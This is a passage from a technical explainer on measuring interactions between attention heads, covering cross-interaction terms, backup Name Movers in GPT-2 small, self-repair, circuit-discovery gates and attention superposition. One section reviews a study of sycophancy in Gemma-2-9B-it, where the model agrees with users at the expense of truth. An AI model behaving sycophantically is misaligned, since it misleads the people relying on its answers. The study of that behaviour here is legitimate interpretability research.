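So far INT has compared one head with everything else. When researchers patch several heads at once, the heads in the set can also interact with each other. For two heads $A$ and $B$, the cross-interaction is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the single effects:

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = \big[Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{A,B\})\big] - \mathrm{NIE}(A) - \mathrm{NIE}(B),$$

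where $Y(\emptyset)$ is the clean output and $Y(\{A,B\})$ the output with both heads noised. For three heads, take the joint effect and subtract the three single effects and the three pair terms. Whatever is left belongs to the triple. Continuing in this way gives, for any set $C$,

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \mathrm{NIE}(M) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \geq 2}} \mathrm{xINT}(T).$$

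The effect of patching a set of components is the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this as a theorem, but it holds for any function of sets, so whether the interaction terms are large enough to matter has to be measured. They were large enough in one of the paper's measurements, on two MLPs of GPT-2 small in the greater-than task. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the output measure by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, for a sum of 0.891. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, so the interaction term was 0.216, more than half of MLP 1's individual effect.

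Now consider a model whose output is 1 when it does the task and 0 when it fails.

When two heads must both act for the output to be 1, noising either one changes the output from 1 to 0, so each single effect is 1. Noising both also gives 0, so the joint effect is 1. The single effects sum to 2, and xINT is −1.

When either of two heads can produce the output alone, noising one changes nothing, so each head's single effect is 0. Noising both reduces the output to 0, so the joint effect is 1 and xINT is +1.

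When any one of three heads can do the job alone, noising one or two of them changes nothing because a remaining head still does it. Every single effect and every pair term is therefore 0, and only the triple term is 1.

| Heads | Each single effect | Each pair term | Triple term | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, both needed | 1 | −1 | – | 1 |
| Two, either suffices | 0 | +1 | – | 1 |
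| Three, any one suffices | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Three, all needed | 1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

Neither kind of pairwise measurement detects the third case. If the three heads are in the same layer, no edges run between them. If they all feed one later reader, noising any single edge into that reader shows no effect. Measuring the interaction of every pair of heads in the model gives zero for all three pairs of these heads. The fourth case shows that the triple term cannot distinguish backup from dependence without the lower terms, because it is +1 whether any one of the three heads suffices or all of them are needed.

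Denoising helps here. In the third case, restoring a single head to a corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1, so each head has a PIE of 1, an NIE of 0 and an INT of −1. The nonzero INT reveals that something else can do the head's job, after only four runs, but it doesn't identify the other two heads. (The signs of INT and xINT are opposite in these examples. Two heads that need each other have an INT of +1 and an xINT of −1.)

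Patching single heads in both directions can still miss heads that matter. Suppose a task needs head A or B, and also needs head C or D. Noising A has no effect because B remains, and denoising A has no effect because C and D are still corrupted. The same is true of the other three heads, so all four have an NIE, PIE and INT of zero. Patching pairs of heads would reveal this arrangement, but if a task has three necessary steps and three interchangeable heads for each, patching any one or two of the nine heads in either direction leaves the output unchanged.

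### What an edge-by-edge search leaves out

The same logic applies to automated circuit discovery, where an algorithm tests edges and deletes those that seem not to matter. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes edges that enter the same receiver as forming AND, OR or ADDER gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes independently.

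An algorithm that noises one edge at a time keeps only one input of an OR gate with inputs A and B. If it noises A's edge first, the behaviour doesn't change, so it deletes that edge. Noising B's edge then breaks the behaviour, because A is already gone, so the algorithm keeps B. Testing B first would have kept A instead. Methods that rank edges by gradients on the clean run can miss both inputs. Denoising finds every input of an OR gate but can miss inputs of an AND gate.

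Chen, Yang and colleagues run each search twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. They applied this to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and then removed one or two edges from the same receiver. For AND gates, removing one edge changed the output about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. The OR result is partly circular, since an edge gets the OR label only if the noising search did not find it. The labels also depend on how many edges each search keeps. If one circuit is much larger than the other, ADDER edges get the wrong label.

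The variation between circuits is better evidence. Chen, Yang and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which two circuits differed. With EdgePruning, a method that learns which edges to keep, pairs of 1,000-edge circuits found by noising alone differed on about 90 more edges than pairs found by the two-way search. With a greedy method, the gap was about 22 edges. We would expect this if noising alone keeps an arbitrary member of each OR gate. The recovered OR gates also almost always joined heads that Wang and colleagues had put in the same class, while the AND gates usually joined heads from different classes. But the two-way circuits reproduced the model's output no better than the noising-only circuits. A circuit can match the model's output with only one of three interchangeable heads, so the usual test of a circuit doesn't show that the other two are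 missing.

### Three inputs and a parity

Exclusive or (XOR) is even harder for pairwise scores to capture. The XOR of three bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, so someone who knows only two of the bits has no idea what the output will be.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) make this exact in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. They start with every input masked by a random bit and then restore the true values, rather than patching heads. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the inputs in $S$ have their true values.

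1. If at least one of the three is still random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so $v(S) = 1/2$.
2. With all three in place, $v(S)$ is the true XOR, either 0 or 1.
3. Adding one input to the fully masked state changes nothing, and neither does adding two. Every single and pair term is 0.
4. The triple term is $1 - 1/2 = +1/2$ or $0 - 1/2 = -1/2$, depending on the true output.

Some pair scores, such as the Shapley-Taylor index, keep each term at its own order, so the triple term adds nothing to them and every pair scores 0. Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, divide higher-order terms among the pairs. For each pair of inputs, this index averages the interaction with the third input masked (0) and with it present (±1/2), which gives ±1/4. Researchers usually read a positive score as cooperation and a negative one as redundancy, but that reading is misleading here because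 the sign depends on which answer is correct, even though the computation is the same.

The theorem covers only this one function with random bits, and Aghilar and colleagues describe it as "not a universal impossibility statement". The problem arises more generally when all the interaction is of order three or higher. The theorem also doesn't carry over directly to noising. If we start with all three true bits in place and an output of 1, randomising any one of them lowers the average output to 1/2, so all three single effects are visible. Under noising, a parity therefore looks like three heads that are all needed, with every effect halved. Noising one or two heads has no visible effect for a different function, the one where any of the three heads suffices.

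Aghilar and colleagues propose giving each input three numbers instead of one. Uniqueness is the smallest improvement the input makes to the prediction in any context. Redundancy is how much its improvement alone exceeds that minimum, and synergy is how much its largest improvement exceeds its improvement alone. Each XOR input has uniqueness 0, redundancy 0 and synergy 1/2, which correctly identifies it as purely cooperative. But finding the smallest and largest improvements requires trying every context, which meant 1,024 subsets for the ten heads they analyzed in the indirect-object circuit.

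### Too many subsets

The obvious objection to measuring interactions is that there are too many subsets of heads to measure. A model with $n$ heads has $2^n$ subsets, which is about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Measuring all 10,296 pairs is feasible, and measuring all 487,344 triples may be, but measuring every subset is not.

One response is to give each head a single score that accounts for interactions. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) treats heads as players in a cooperative game, where each head can be switched on or off. A head's Shapley value is the average improvement from switching it on, taken over all possible orders of switching on the heads. These values add up to the total effect, but they do so by dividing the interactions among the heads, so they don't show which heads belong together. For example, three heads get 1/3 each whether any one of them suffices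 or all three are needed.

An exact Shapley value also needs all $2^n$ evaluations, so *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) samples random orders for removing heads and uses two shortcuts. It stops following an order once fewer than half the heads remain, and it stops sampling a head once it is statistically clear whether its value is positive or negative. The first shortcut skips contexts where most heads are missing, which are the ones where a head with many backups would matter.

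Another approach is to calculate the terms for small subsets and ignore the rest. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. They come from the same successive subtraction as xINT. A head's Shapley value is the sum of the dividends of all the sets containing it, each divided by the number of heads in that set. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, keeps only the terms for single heads and pairs. He justifies this partly by the triple terms he calculated for BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama, which were all negative and which he interprets as redundancy among heads.

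Bouchaffra's results only weakly support stopping at pairs. The triple term he reports for heads 0, 1 and 2 in the first layer of GPT-2 is negative, but at −5.403 it is about as large in magnitude as the pair terms, which run from 5.4 to 6.2. His terms also describe how far the heads' attention varies together, not how the heads affect the model's output. He recorded which token each head attended to most over 500 examples, then calculated the entropy of these records, a measure of how varied they are.

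The third problem is the sample size. The entropy of 500 examples cannot exceed $\ln 500 \approx 6.215$, which it reaches when every example produces a different record. Nearly all the pair terms for BERT equal this limit. If heads 0 and 2 of GPT-2 have also reached it, the triple term must equal minus the entropy of head 1, which its pair terms suggest is about 5.4. The triple terms are therefore probably negative because there are too few examples. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. But when up to about 12% of heads were removed, random choice sometimes did better.

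Truncation can give very inaccurate predictions even when the measurements are perfect. In the example of ten heads and one key, each pair term is 0.0094 and each triple term is 0.0098, only slightly more than the single effect of 0.0080, but there are 45 pairs and 120 triples. Removing all ten heads has an actual effect of 0.946, and the table shows the predictions obtained by adding up the exact terms.

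| Largest subsets included | Predicted fall in attention |
|---|---|
| single heads | 0.08 |
| pairs | 0.50 |
| triples | 1.69 |
| sets of 4 | 3.09 |
| sets of 5 | 1.92 |
| sets of 6 | −1.44 |
| sets of 7 | 0.43 |
| sets of 8 | 1.86 |
| sets of 9 | 0.81 |
| all ten | 0.95 |

Adding the terms for triples gives an estimated fall in attention of more than 1, which is impossible, and adding the terms for sets of four makes the estimate worse. The pair terms alone show that the heads interact, but give little idea of how much.

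In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) don't fix the size of the subsets in advance. They assume that only a few interactions are large, and that a large interaction among several components comes with large ones among subsets of those components. They switch off random sets of components, record the output each time, fit decision trees to the results, and extract the main interactions from the trees. Random sets can reveal effects that switching off one head in the clean run would miss. If any one of three heads suffices, each head has no effect on its own, but it does matter when the other two are off, which is a quarter of the time. With ten such heads, the chance falls to 1 in 512. The XOR of three inputs violates the second assumption, and their simulations confirmed that the trees do poorly on functions that violate it.

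The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and multiple-choice questions about American history, and covered three layers (96 heads) at a time. Keeping the heads selected by the method left the model more accurate than keeping those selected by their single effects or keeping the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers than in earlier ones. However, the assumption that interactions are nested was checked on words and image patches, not on heads.

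*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) calls modelling head interactions "unnecessary for our use case". Its method estimates only the effects of single heads, using runs with many heads switched off. On Llama 3.1 8B, it found five heads for school mathematics whose removal hurt accuracy about as much as removing the five that ProxySPEX found. It needed 300 evaluations to search all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX had 500 to search 96, though the original ProxySPEX experiments used 5,000 for a search of that size. The goal was also to find a few heads that matter a great deal, which is the easiest case for a method based on single effects. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the method would find a set of heads that back each other up.

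The remaining option is to measure the interaction between whole groups, treating group $G$ as one component and group $H$ as another. This takes four runs however many heads the groups contain, one with neither group patched, one with each patched alone, and one with both patched. The group-level xINT is the sum of the terms for every subset that includes heads from both groups, so it includes high-order interactions without anyone having to list them. For the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit and the other 118 heads of GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a group-level xINT of −2.52 in logit difference, larger in magnitude than the 118 heads' own effect of 1.44.

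Positive and negative terms can cancel in such a sum, so a group-level xINT of zero doesn't prove that the groups are independent. The value also depends on how the heads are grouped. If any one of heads A, B and C is enough to perform the task, xINT is +1 when A and B are tested together against C, but 0 when A is tested against B and C is in neither group.

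## Heads that replace or depend on one another

An attention head looks unimportant when removed alone if another head can take over its role. When heads form a chain, with each depending on the one before it, every head in the chain can look responsible for the entire result. Both relations appeared in the indirect-object circuit, where substitution was found first.

### Removing the Name Movers

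Every class of heads in the circuit has several members, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any. They mean-ablated all three Name Movers in GPT-2 small at once. These heads copy the answer to the output, so the model should have failed, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Repeating the path patching from each head to the logits, with the Name Movers still ablated, revealed new heads supplying the name. The eight with the largest direct effect are called Backup Name Movers. In the intact model, four of them resemble Name Movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses and copies the second "John".

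Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by their effect after the knockout, not by how much that effect had grown. A head that contributed just as much before the knockout could therefore get the label too.

### Why the completeness test removes heads twice

Because the model has backup heads, Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by removing the same heads from it and from the whole model. Suppose the model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either is enough for the task. A proposed circuit containing only $C_1$ reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly. But if $C_1$ is removed from both the proposed circuit and the model, the proposed circuit has no heads left, while the model still does the task using $C_2$.

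Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the heads in $C$ are working, and let $M$ be the full model. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

should be small.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test one by one. "Interpretability in the Wild" therefore tested ten random subsets, each class of heads, and ten subsets that a greedy search picked to make the gap between the circuit's performance and the model's as large as possible when the same heads were removed from both. It ran the same tests on a naive circuit that left out the Backup and Negative Name Movers. The random subsets and whole classes were enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete, because the model kept working after removals that disabled the circuit. The full circuit passed those two tests, so adding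 the Backup and Negative Name Movers had fixed an omission. But the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether each head in the circuit is needed. Removing one head from the intact circuit can understate its importance if other heads can substitute for it, so for each head they looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes its effect visible. For most heads, removing the rest of the head's class was enough. Once these other heads were gone, removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, a low threshold that some heads barely met.

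### Self-repair in other models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that such compensation also happens outside the one task Wang and colleagues studied. When they ablated whole attention layers in a larger language model, later layers made up for part of the loss. They also found that late MLPs lower the logit of the leading token, and lower it less when its lead is smaller.

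In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several model families, using ordinary training text. The models' self-repair was partial and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. One mechanism was the final normalisation, which can scale up the rest of the residual stream when the head's output is missing. This restored up to about 30% of the head's direct effect. The other was a small set of MLP neurons that partly cancel the head's output when it is present and stop when it is absent. Neither mechanism involves a backup head, so recovery from an ablation does not by itself show that one exists.

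### A head's effect with another head gone

The cross-interaction (xINT) of heads A and B is also the change in A's effect when B is removed. Suppose A helps with the task. If its effect grows when B is removed, one head can partly replace the other. If its effect shrinks, one head works through the other.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small on 1,000 indirect-object prompts, replacing activations with those from a prompt with three unrelated names. They paired each of the four S-Inhibition Heads with each of the nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads. All 36 pairs had a negative cross-interaction, from −0.004 to −0.503 in logit difference, as expected if the heads form a chain. The weakest interactions are too small to matter, though their sign was still statistically clear.

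The heads in this chain generally rank higher by noising than by denoising, while the reverse is true of the backup heads. All nine of the earlier heads are among the model's top 26 by noising, but only Induction Head 5.5 is by denoising, in 19th place. The corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads gives the later ones little to use. The four backup heads that resemble Name Movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

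Three of those four heads, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, had almost the same effects with and without the Name Movers, and the cross-interaction was at most 0.02 in magnitude, so the Name Movers are not what hides them. Other heads did act as backups. Without the Name Movers, the effect of 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and those of 10.6 and 11.9 grew by 0.10 and 0.07.

The result for the three heads doesn't flatly contradict Wang and colleagues, who used mean ablation and counted only a head's direct effect on the logits, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues counted the whole effect, including what passes through later heads. It is also possible that the three heads and a third group both replace the Name Movers, an arrangement that no pairwise test would detect. Something in the model makes the three heads matter less on the clean prompt, and the measurement rules out only that the Name Movers do this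 alone.

The sign of the cross-interaction also needs careful interpretation when a head hurts the model's performance. In the table, a head's effect is how much patching it lowers the logit difference, so a negative effect means the model does better without that head.

| Head | Removed first | Effect before | Effect after | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup 10.2 | Name Movers | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
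| Backup 11.2 | Name Movers | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |
| Negative 10.7 | Name Movers | −1.25 | 0.27 | +1.52 |
| Negative 10.7 | S-Inhibition 8.6 | −1.25 | −0.62 | +0.63 |
| Negative 11.10 | S-Inhibition 8.6 | −0.83 | −0.41 | +0.42 |

All five values are positive, but the last two rows show dependence. Without head 8.6, the Negative Name Movers lose half their effect in pushing down the right name. The cross-interaction is positive when a harmful head becomes less harmful, just as it is when a helpful head becomes more helpful. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the two effects themselves, not only the sign of their difference.

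The third row also suggests that much of the recovery after the knockout comes from a head that isn't classed as a backup. Head 10.7 goes from suppressing the correct name to slightly promoting it, a change of 1.52. The increases for 10.2, 10.6, 11.2 and 11.9 total 1.03. These numbers come from removing one further head at a time, so they don't add up to the full recovery, but they make it hard to explain the 5% figure by replacement alone.

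The heads outside the circuit also change their effect when the circuit is patched. Patching all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while patching only the circuit's 26 lowered it by 4.75. The drop was larger with the circuit-only patch on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is patched. If the intact model started near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, patching every head brought the logit difference close to zero, and patching only the circuit made it negative, in favor of the wrong name. Measured by the drop from patching it, the circuit would account for 129% of what the heads contribute.

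### Every subset of ten heads

These measurements cover only a few of the circuit's possible states. Aghilar and colleagues took ten of its heads, ran all 1,024 combinations with each head either working or mean-ablated, and repeated the set with five random seeds for the prompts. The ten heads were the three Name Movers, the four S-Inhibition Heads, Induction Head 5.5, Duplicate Token Head 3.0 and Previous Token Head 4.11.

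For each pair of heads, they compared the gain from having both with the sum of the gains from having each alone, in each of the 256 states of the other eight heads. A pair's synergy is the most by which the joint gain exceeds the sum in any state, and its redundancy is the most by which the joint gain falls short of it.

| Roles of the two heads | Pairs | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
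| Induction, S-Inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction, Previous Token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Name Mover, Name Mover | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate Token, S-Inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| S-Inhibition, S-Inhibition | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate Token, Induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

Synergy here corresponds to a negative cross-interaction in the earlier measurements, because Aghilar and colleagues measure gains from adding heads and Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure losses from removing them. Both groups therefore found, with different kinds of ablation, that the S-Inhibition Heads depend on the Induction and Duplicate Token Heads. The table also shows one clear case of substitution, between heads 3.0 and 5.5. Both supply the position of the first "John", by different routes, and having both did not help more than the sum of having each in any state.

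Aghilar and colleagues' averages show more synergy than redundancy between heads with the same role, for both Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads, although they describe such pairs as mainly redundant. Two Name Movers can evidently substitute for each other in one state of the circuit and reinforce each other in another. These are averages of extreme values, so the typical interaction between two heads could be much smaller.

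The S-Inhibition Heads and heads 5.5 and 3.0, which come earlier in the chain, each improved the result in all 512 states of the other nine heads. The Name Movers, at the end of the chain, and head 4.11 did not improve it in every state. Head 10.0 scored −0.24 on its own, which would make it look slightly harmful, but it raised the logit difference by 0.78 in the best state of the other nine heads.

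Head 9.6 had the opposite effect, lowering the logit difference by 1.21 in its worst state. Aghilar and colleagues read this as a sign of the backup behaviour that Wang and colleagues had described. Another possible explanation involves head 10.7. None of the ten heads is a Backup or Negative Name Mover, so both classes stayed active in all 1,024 runs. Since 10.7 lowers the logit difference only while the Name Movers are working, a Name Mover that contributes little in some state could still reduce that difference by triggering 10.7. Telling these explanations apart would require adding 10.7 and a few backup heads to the set, and each extra head doubles the number of runs.

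### Heads that share keys and values

Mistral-7B, a larger open model, has 32 attention heads per layer, arranged in key-value groups of four. The heads in a group read the same information, so some may well do similar work, and patching only one could leave the others still doing it.

*A Implies B* (2024) tests this on small logic problems. The prompt gives two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", then states that A is true, B is false and D is true, and asks for the value of C. The model should begin its proof with "A", because that fact determines C. Changing the question from C to E changes the correct first token to "D", so patching a head from one version into the other shows whether the head carries information about which variable the question asks for.

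Heads 9.25 and 9.26 had only modest scores when patched individually, but patching their whole key-value group, 9.24 to 9.27, gave a high score. Both heads also attend to the rule that the question concerns, so they were included in the circuit as rule-locating heads. A second experiment supported this choice. It swapped the order of the two rules, which moves the relevant rule without changing the answer. Replacing the group's shared keys with those from the swapped prompt increased the model's prediction error. Only two other key-value groups in the model had comparably strong effects, and both also contain rule-locating heads.

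Patching four heads usually has a larger effect than patching one, whether or not the heads replace each other. A high group score shows backup only if it exceeds the sum of the four single scores, and comparing it with the score for four heads from different groups would show whether sharing keys and values matters. Heads grouped by the architecture are convenient to patch together, but they need not form a functional unit, and here the circuit includes only two of the four.

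In the same circuit, whole families of heads depend on one another in series. Rule-locating heads find the relevant rule, mover heads carry the information to the last token, fact-processing heads read the facts, and decision heads pick the answer. The test let only the circuit's heads respond to the real prompt and fixed all other heads to their outputs on the altered one. A score of 1 means the model favors the right answer as strongly as usual, and −1 means it favors the altered prompt's answer just as strongly.

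| Heads responding to the real prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| all four families | 0.98 |
| all but the rule-locating heads | −1.02 |
| all but the mover heads | −0.99 |
| all but the fact-processing heads | −0.25 |
| all but the decision heads | −0.89 |
| none | −1.00 |

Removing the rule-locating heads alone did as much damage as removing all four families of heads at once. The damage from removing each family separately adds up to 7.07, while removing all four together caused damage of only 1.98. A chain in which each step needs the one before would be expected to produce this gap. In Gemma-2-9B, removing any one family also destroyed most of the behaviour.

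### Joint damage has to exceed the sum

The comparison with a sum is easy to leave out. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model, 948 situations involving social pressure and instructed it to play people who agree for different reasons, such as warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict. They then ablated heads and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ.

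Jain and colleagues examined 96 heads and found 26 that mattered more for agreement out of warmth than for the other two kinds of agreement. Removing two of these, heads 22.9 and 22.3, together caused much more disruption than removing either alone, which they call synergy. In another subgroup, removing a second head added little disruption. They call this redundancy and attribute it to heads compensating for one another.

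Neither label follows from these observations. Removing two unrelated heads would also do more damage than removing either one alone. If two heads compensated for each other, removing the second should add a lot of disruption, because nothing would be left to compensate. Removing the second head adds little damage when one head depends on the other's output. It could also add little because a third head was compensating for both.

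KL divergence complicates the comparison further because, for small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two unrelated heads shift the logits by the same amount in the same direction, and removing either one produces a divergence of $d$. Removing both doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence to about $4d$, twice the sum of the single effects. So a joint effect well above the sum does not prove that the heads interact inside the model. A logit difference avoids this problem because such shifts add.

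The practical importance is modest in this case, because removing all of the highest-priority heads for agreement out of warmth at once caused less than 5% of the disruption that removing the whole layer's output would cause.

### Is backup learned or created by the ablation?

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. Training without dropout never removes a head, so it doesn't directly reward having a spare one.

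Wang and colleagues also thought that training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that redundancy was more likely when researchers look at a narrow slice of the model's training data. Heads that do different jobs across ordinary text may happen to give the same answer on sentences about Mary and John. The eight backup heads behave differently from one another in the intact model, which fits this explanation well.

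Some of the compensation could be caused by the ablation itself. A mean-ablated head outputs an average that no actual prompt produces, so later heads receive input unlike anything in training. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from real prompts instead of averages and still saw head 10.2 take over. But their model was also in an artificial state, because some heads were processing one prompt and the rest another.

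Normalisation can't account for most of the observed changes. A change in the final scaling multiplies every head's direct effect by the same factor, so it can't make the effect of head 10.2 six times as large, leave those of 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 nearly unchanged, and turn that of 11.2 from harmful to helpful. The measured effects also include indirect routes through later layers, so this argument isn't conclusive, but such different changes suggest that at least some heads respond specifically to the missing Name Movers.

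Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, that each layer refines a running prediction. A later head that adds whatever is still missing would contribute more when earlier heads have written less. Training would then have produced this response as part of ordinary prediction, not to protect against damage. If so, the response should also appear without ablation. One could test this by finding natural prompts on which the Name Movers write the right name only weakly and checking whether head 10.2 writes it more strongly there.

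## Computations spread over several heads

Heads in different layers share one computation when a later head adds whatever earlier heads left out. Heads in the same layer can also share one, because training doesn't require each computation to have its own head.

### Training fixes only the total

At position $i$, an attention layer adds

$$\sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV}\, x_j$$

to the residual stream, where $h$ runs over the heads and $j$ over the positions. Later layers receive the heads' outputs only as this total. Two ways of dividing the work that give the same total on every input therefore lead to the same predictions and the same training loss.

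Suppose a prediction needs information from tokens A and B in the proportions 0.6 and 0.4. One head could attend to the tokens with those weights. Two heads can also do it if each has a gain of 0.5, meaning its $W_{OV}$ halves the information the head moves.

| | Gain | Attention to A | Attention to B | Moved from A | Moved from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
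| Head 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Total | | | | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The total is right, although neither attention pattern shows 0.6 and 0.4. Head 1 could also put any other weight $p$ between 0.2 and 1 on A, as long as head 2 puts $1.2 - p$ on it.

Single-head ablation is misleading here. Without head 1, the layer moves 0.15 from A and 0.35 from B, so a researcher might call head 2 the head that favours B. This describes head 2 correctly, but the layer as a whole favours A, and another training run could have divided that computation differently between the heads.

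Sometimes one head isn't enough. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) cites a result that no single head followed by a linear classifier can compute the XOR of two bits. The proof is short. The head's output is a weighted average $(w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2)/(w_1 + w_2)$, where the weight $w_k$ and the value $v_k$ depend only on bit $k$. This average exceeds a threshold $t$ exactly when

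$$w_1(v_1 - t) + w_2(v_2 - t) > 0 ,$$

which has the form $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) > 0$. For XOR, $f_1(0)+f_2(1)$ and $f_1(1)+f_2(0)$ must both be positive, while $f_1(0)+f_2(0)$ and $f_1(1)+f_2(1)$ must not be. But the first two expressions have the same sum as the last two, so this is impossible.

Two attention heads can compute the XOR of two bits. One attends to a 1 if there is one and writes 1, and the other attends to a 0 if there is one and also writes 1. Their outputs add up to 2 when the bits differ and to 1 when they are the same, so the XOR appears only in the sum. A single head would also be enough if it were followed by a neural network instead of a linear classifier. Most transformers have an MLP after each attention layer, so they could compute the XOR either way.

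### Heads trained on a known computation

These examples show only that heads can share a computation. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* tests whether trained heads do, using factored sequence processes. The hidden state behind such a sequence has several independent parts, called factors, and the best predictor updates its estimate of each factor separately. For example, each token might carry a letter and a digit, with the letters following one random rule and the digits another.

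The trained transformers represented the factors in perpendicular parts of the residual stream, but they did not always use separate heads for each factor. Some heads specialised in one factor, some combined with other heads to update one factor, and some contributed to several. This arrangement depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the generating process (the eigenvalues that describe how its influence on later tokens fades).

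The two heads from the table show how one head can serve several factors. Suppose their gains can differ between letters and digits. With gains of 0.5 and 0.5, the heads move letter information in the proportions 0.6 from A and 0.4 from B. If digit information has to move in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1, gains of 1 and 0 work. If a third factor requires information from B alone, gains of −0.5 and 1.5 work, because the contributions from A cancel. Combining two different patterns over two tokens can give any pair of weights, so neither pattern has to match the weights required for any factor.

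The paper's solution is a quantity called effective subspace attention, which combines the heads' attention patterns with what their $W_{OV}$ matrices write into the part of the residual stream belonging to one factor. In the two-head example, it is calculated by multiplying each head's pattern by its gain for that factor and adding the results. For letters, this gives $0.5 \times (0.9, 0.1) + 0.5 \times (0.3, 0.7) = (0.6, 0.4)$, and the result is the same however the computation is split between the heads. In the trained transformers, effective subspace attention recovered each factor's contribution even where individual heads' patterns could not be interpreted.

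This is good evidence that a head that is hard to interpret on its own can be part of a precise computation. The method is harder to apply to a language model, where no one knows the factors or their subspaces in advance. If the subspace is badly chosen, the sum could be as hard to interpret as the separate patterns.

### Attention superposition

An MLP can represent more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern of activation over several neurons. This is called superposition. The features interfere with one another, but not much if only a few are active at once. According to the attention superposition hypothesis, an attention layer similarly implements more attention computations than it has heads by spreading each computation over several heads.

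Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* presented the first toy example. Researchers trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams were unusually frequent. A skip-trigram has the form "A … B C", like "keep … in mind". All the trigrams began with the same token, so a single head would mix up their endings, as when "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" produce "keep … in bay". When these trigrams outnumbered the heads, the models spread each trigram over at least two heads.

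Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) cast doubt on this interpretation. The researchers had worked out how a two-head model could solve the task. Take the trigrams "0 … 1, then 4" and "0 … 2, then 5":

1. Head 0 attends to the current token and promotes the ending that would be right if a 0 had occurred, which is 4 after a 1 and 5 after a 2.
2. If there is a 0 in the context, head 1 attends to it and writes nothing, so head 0's prediction stands.
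3. If there is no 0, head 1 attends to the current token and writes the negative of head 0's output, and the two cancel.

Two heads can handle many trigrams this way, so the original models had enough heads. The researchers wrote that they were no longer sure "attention head superposition" was the best description. Trained models did not separate the two jobs this neatly, and each head handled a subset of the trigrams. The example is still useful for thinking about groups of heads, because the condition "only if there was a 0" depends on both heads together.

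In a toy model built in response, the heads share work for a different reason. Two earlier positions hold numbers from 1 to 4, and the answer depends on which two numbers they are, in either order. The first head learned to attend to a 2 if there is one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. The second learned the reverse order. Given a 3 and a 4, the first head attends to the 3. That rules out a 2, so it promotes the answers for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attends to the 4, which rules out a 1, so it promotes the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one both heads promote. But a single head with at least four dimensions can also solve this task, so here too the heads share work even though there is no shortage of heads.

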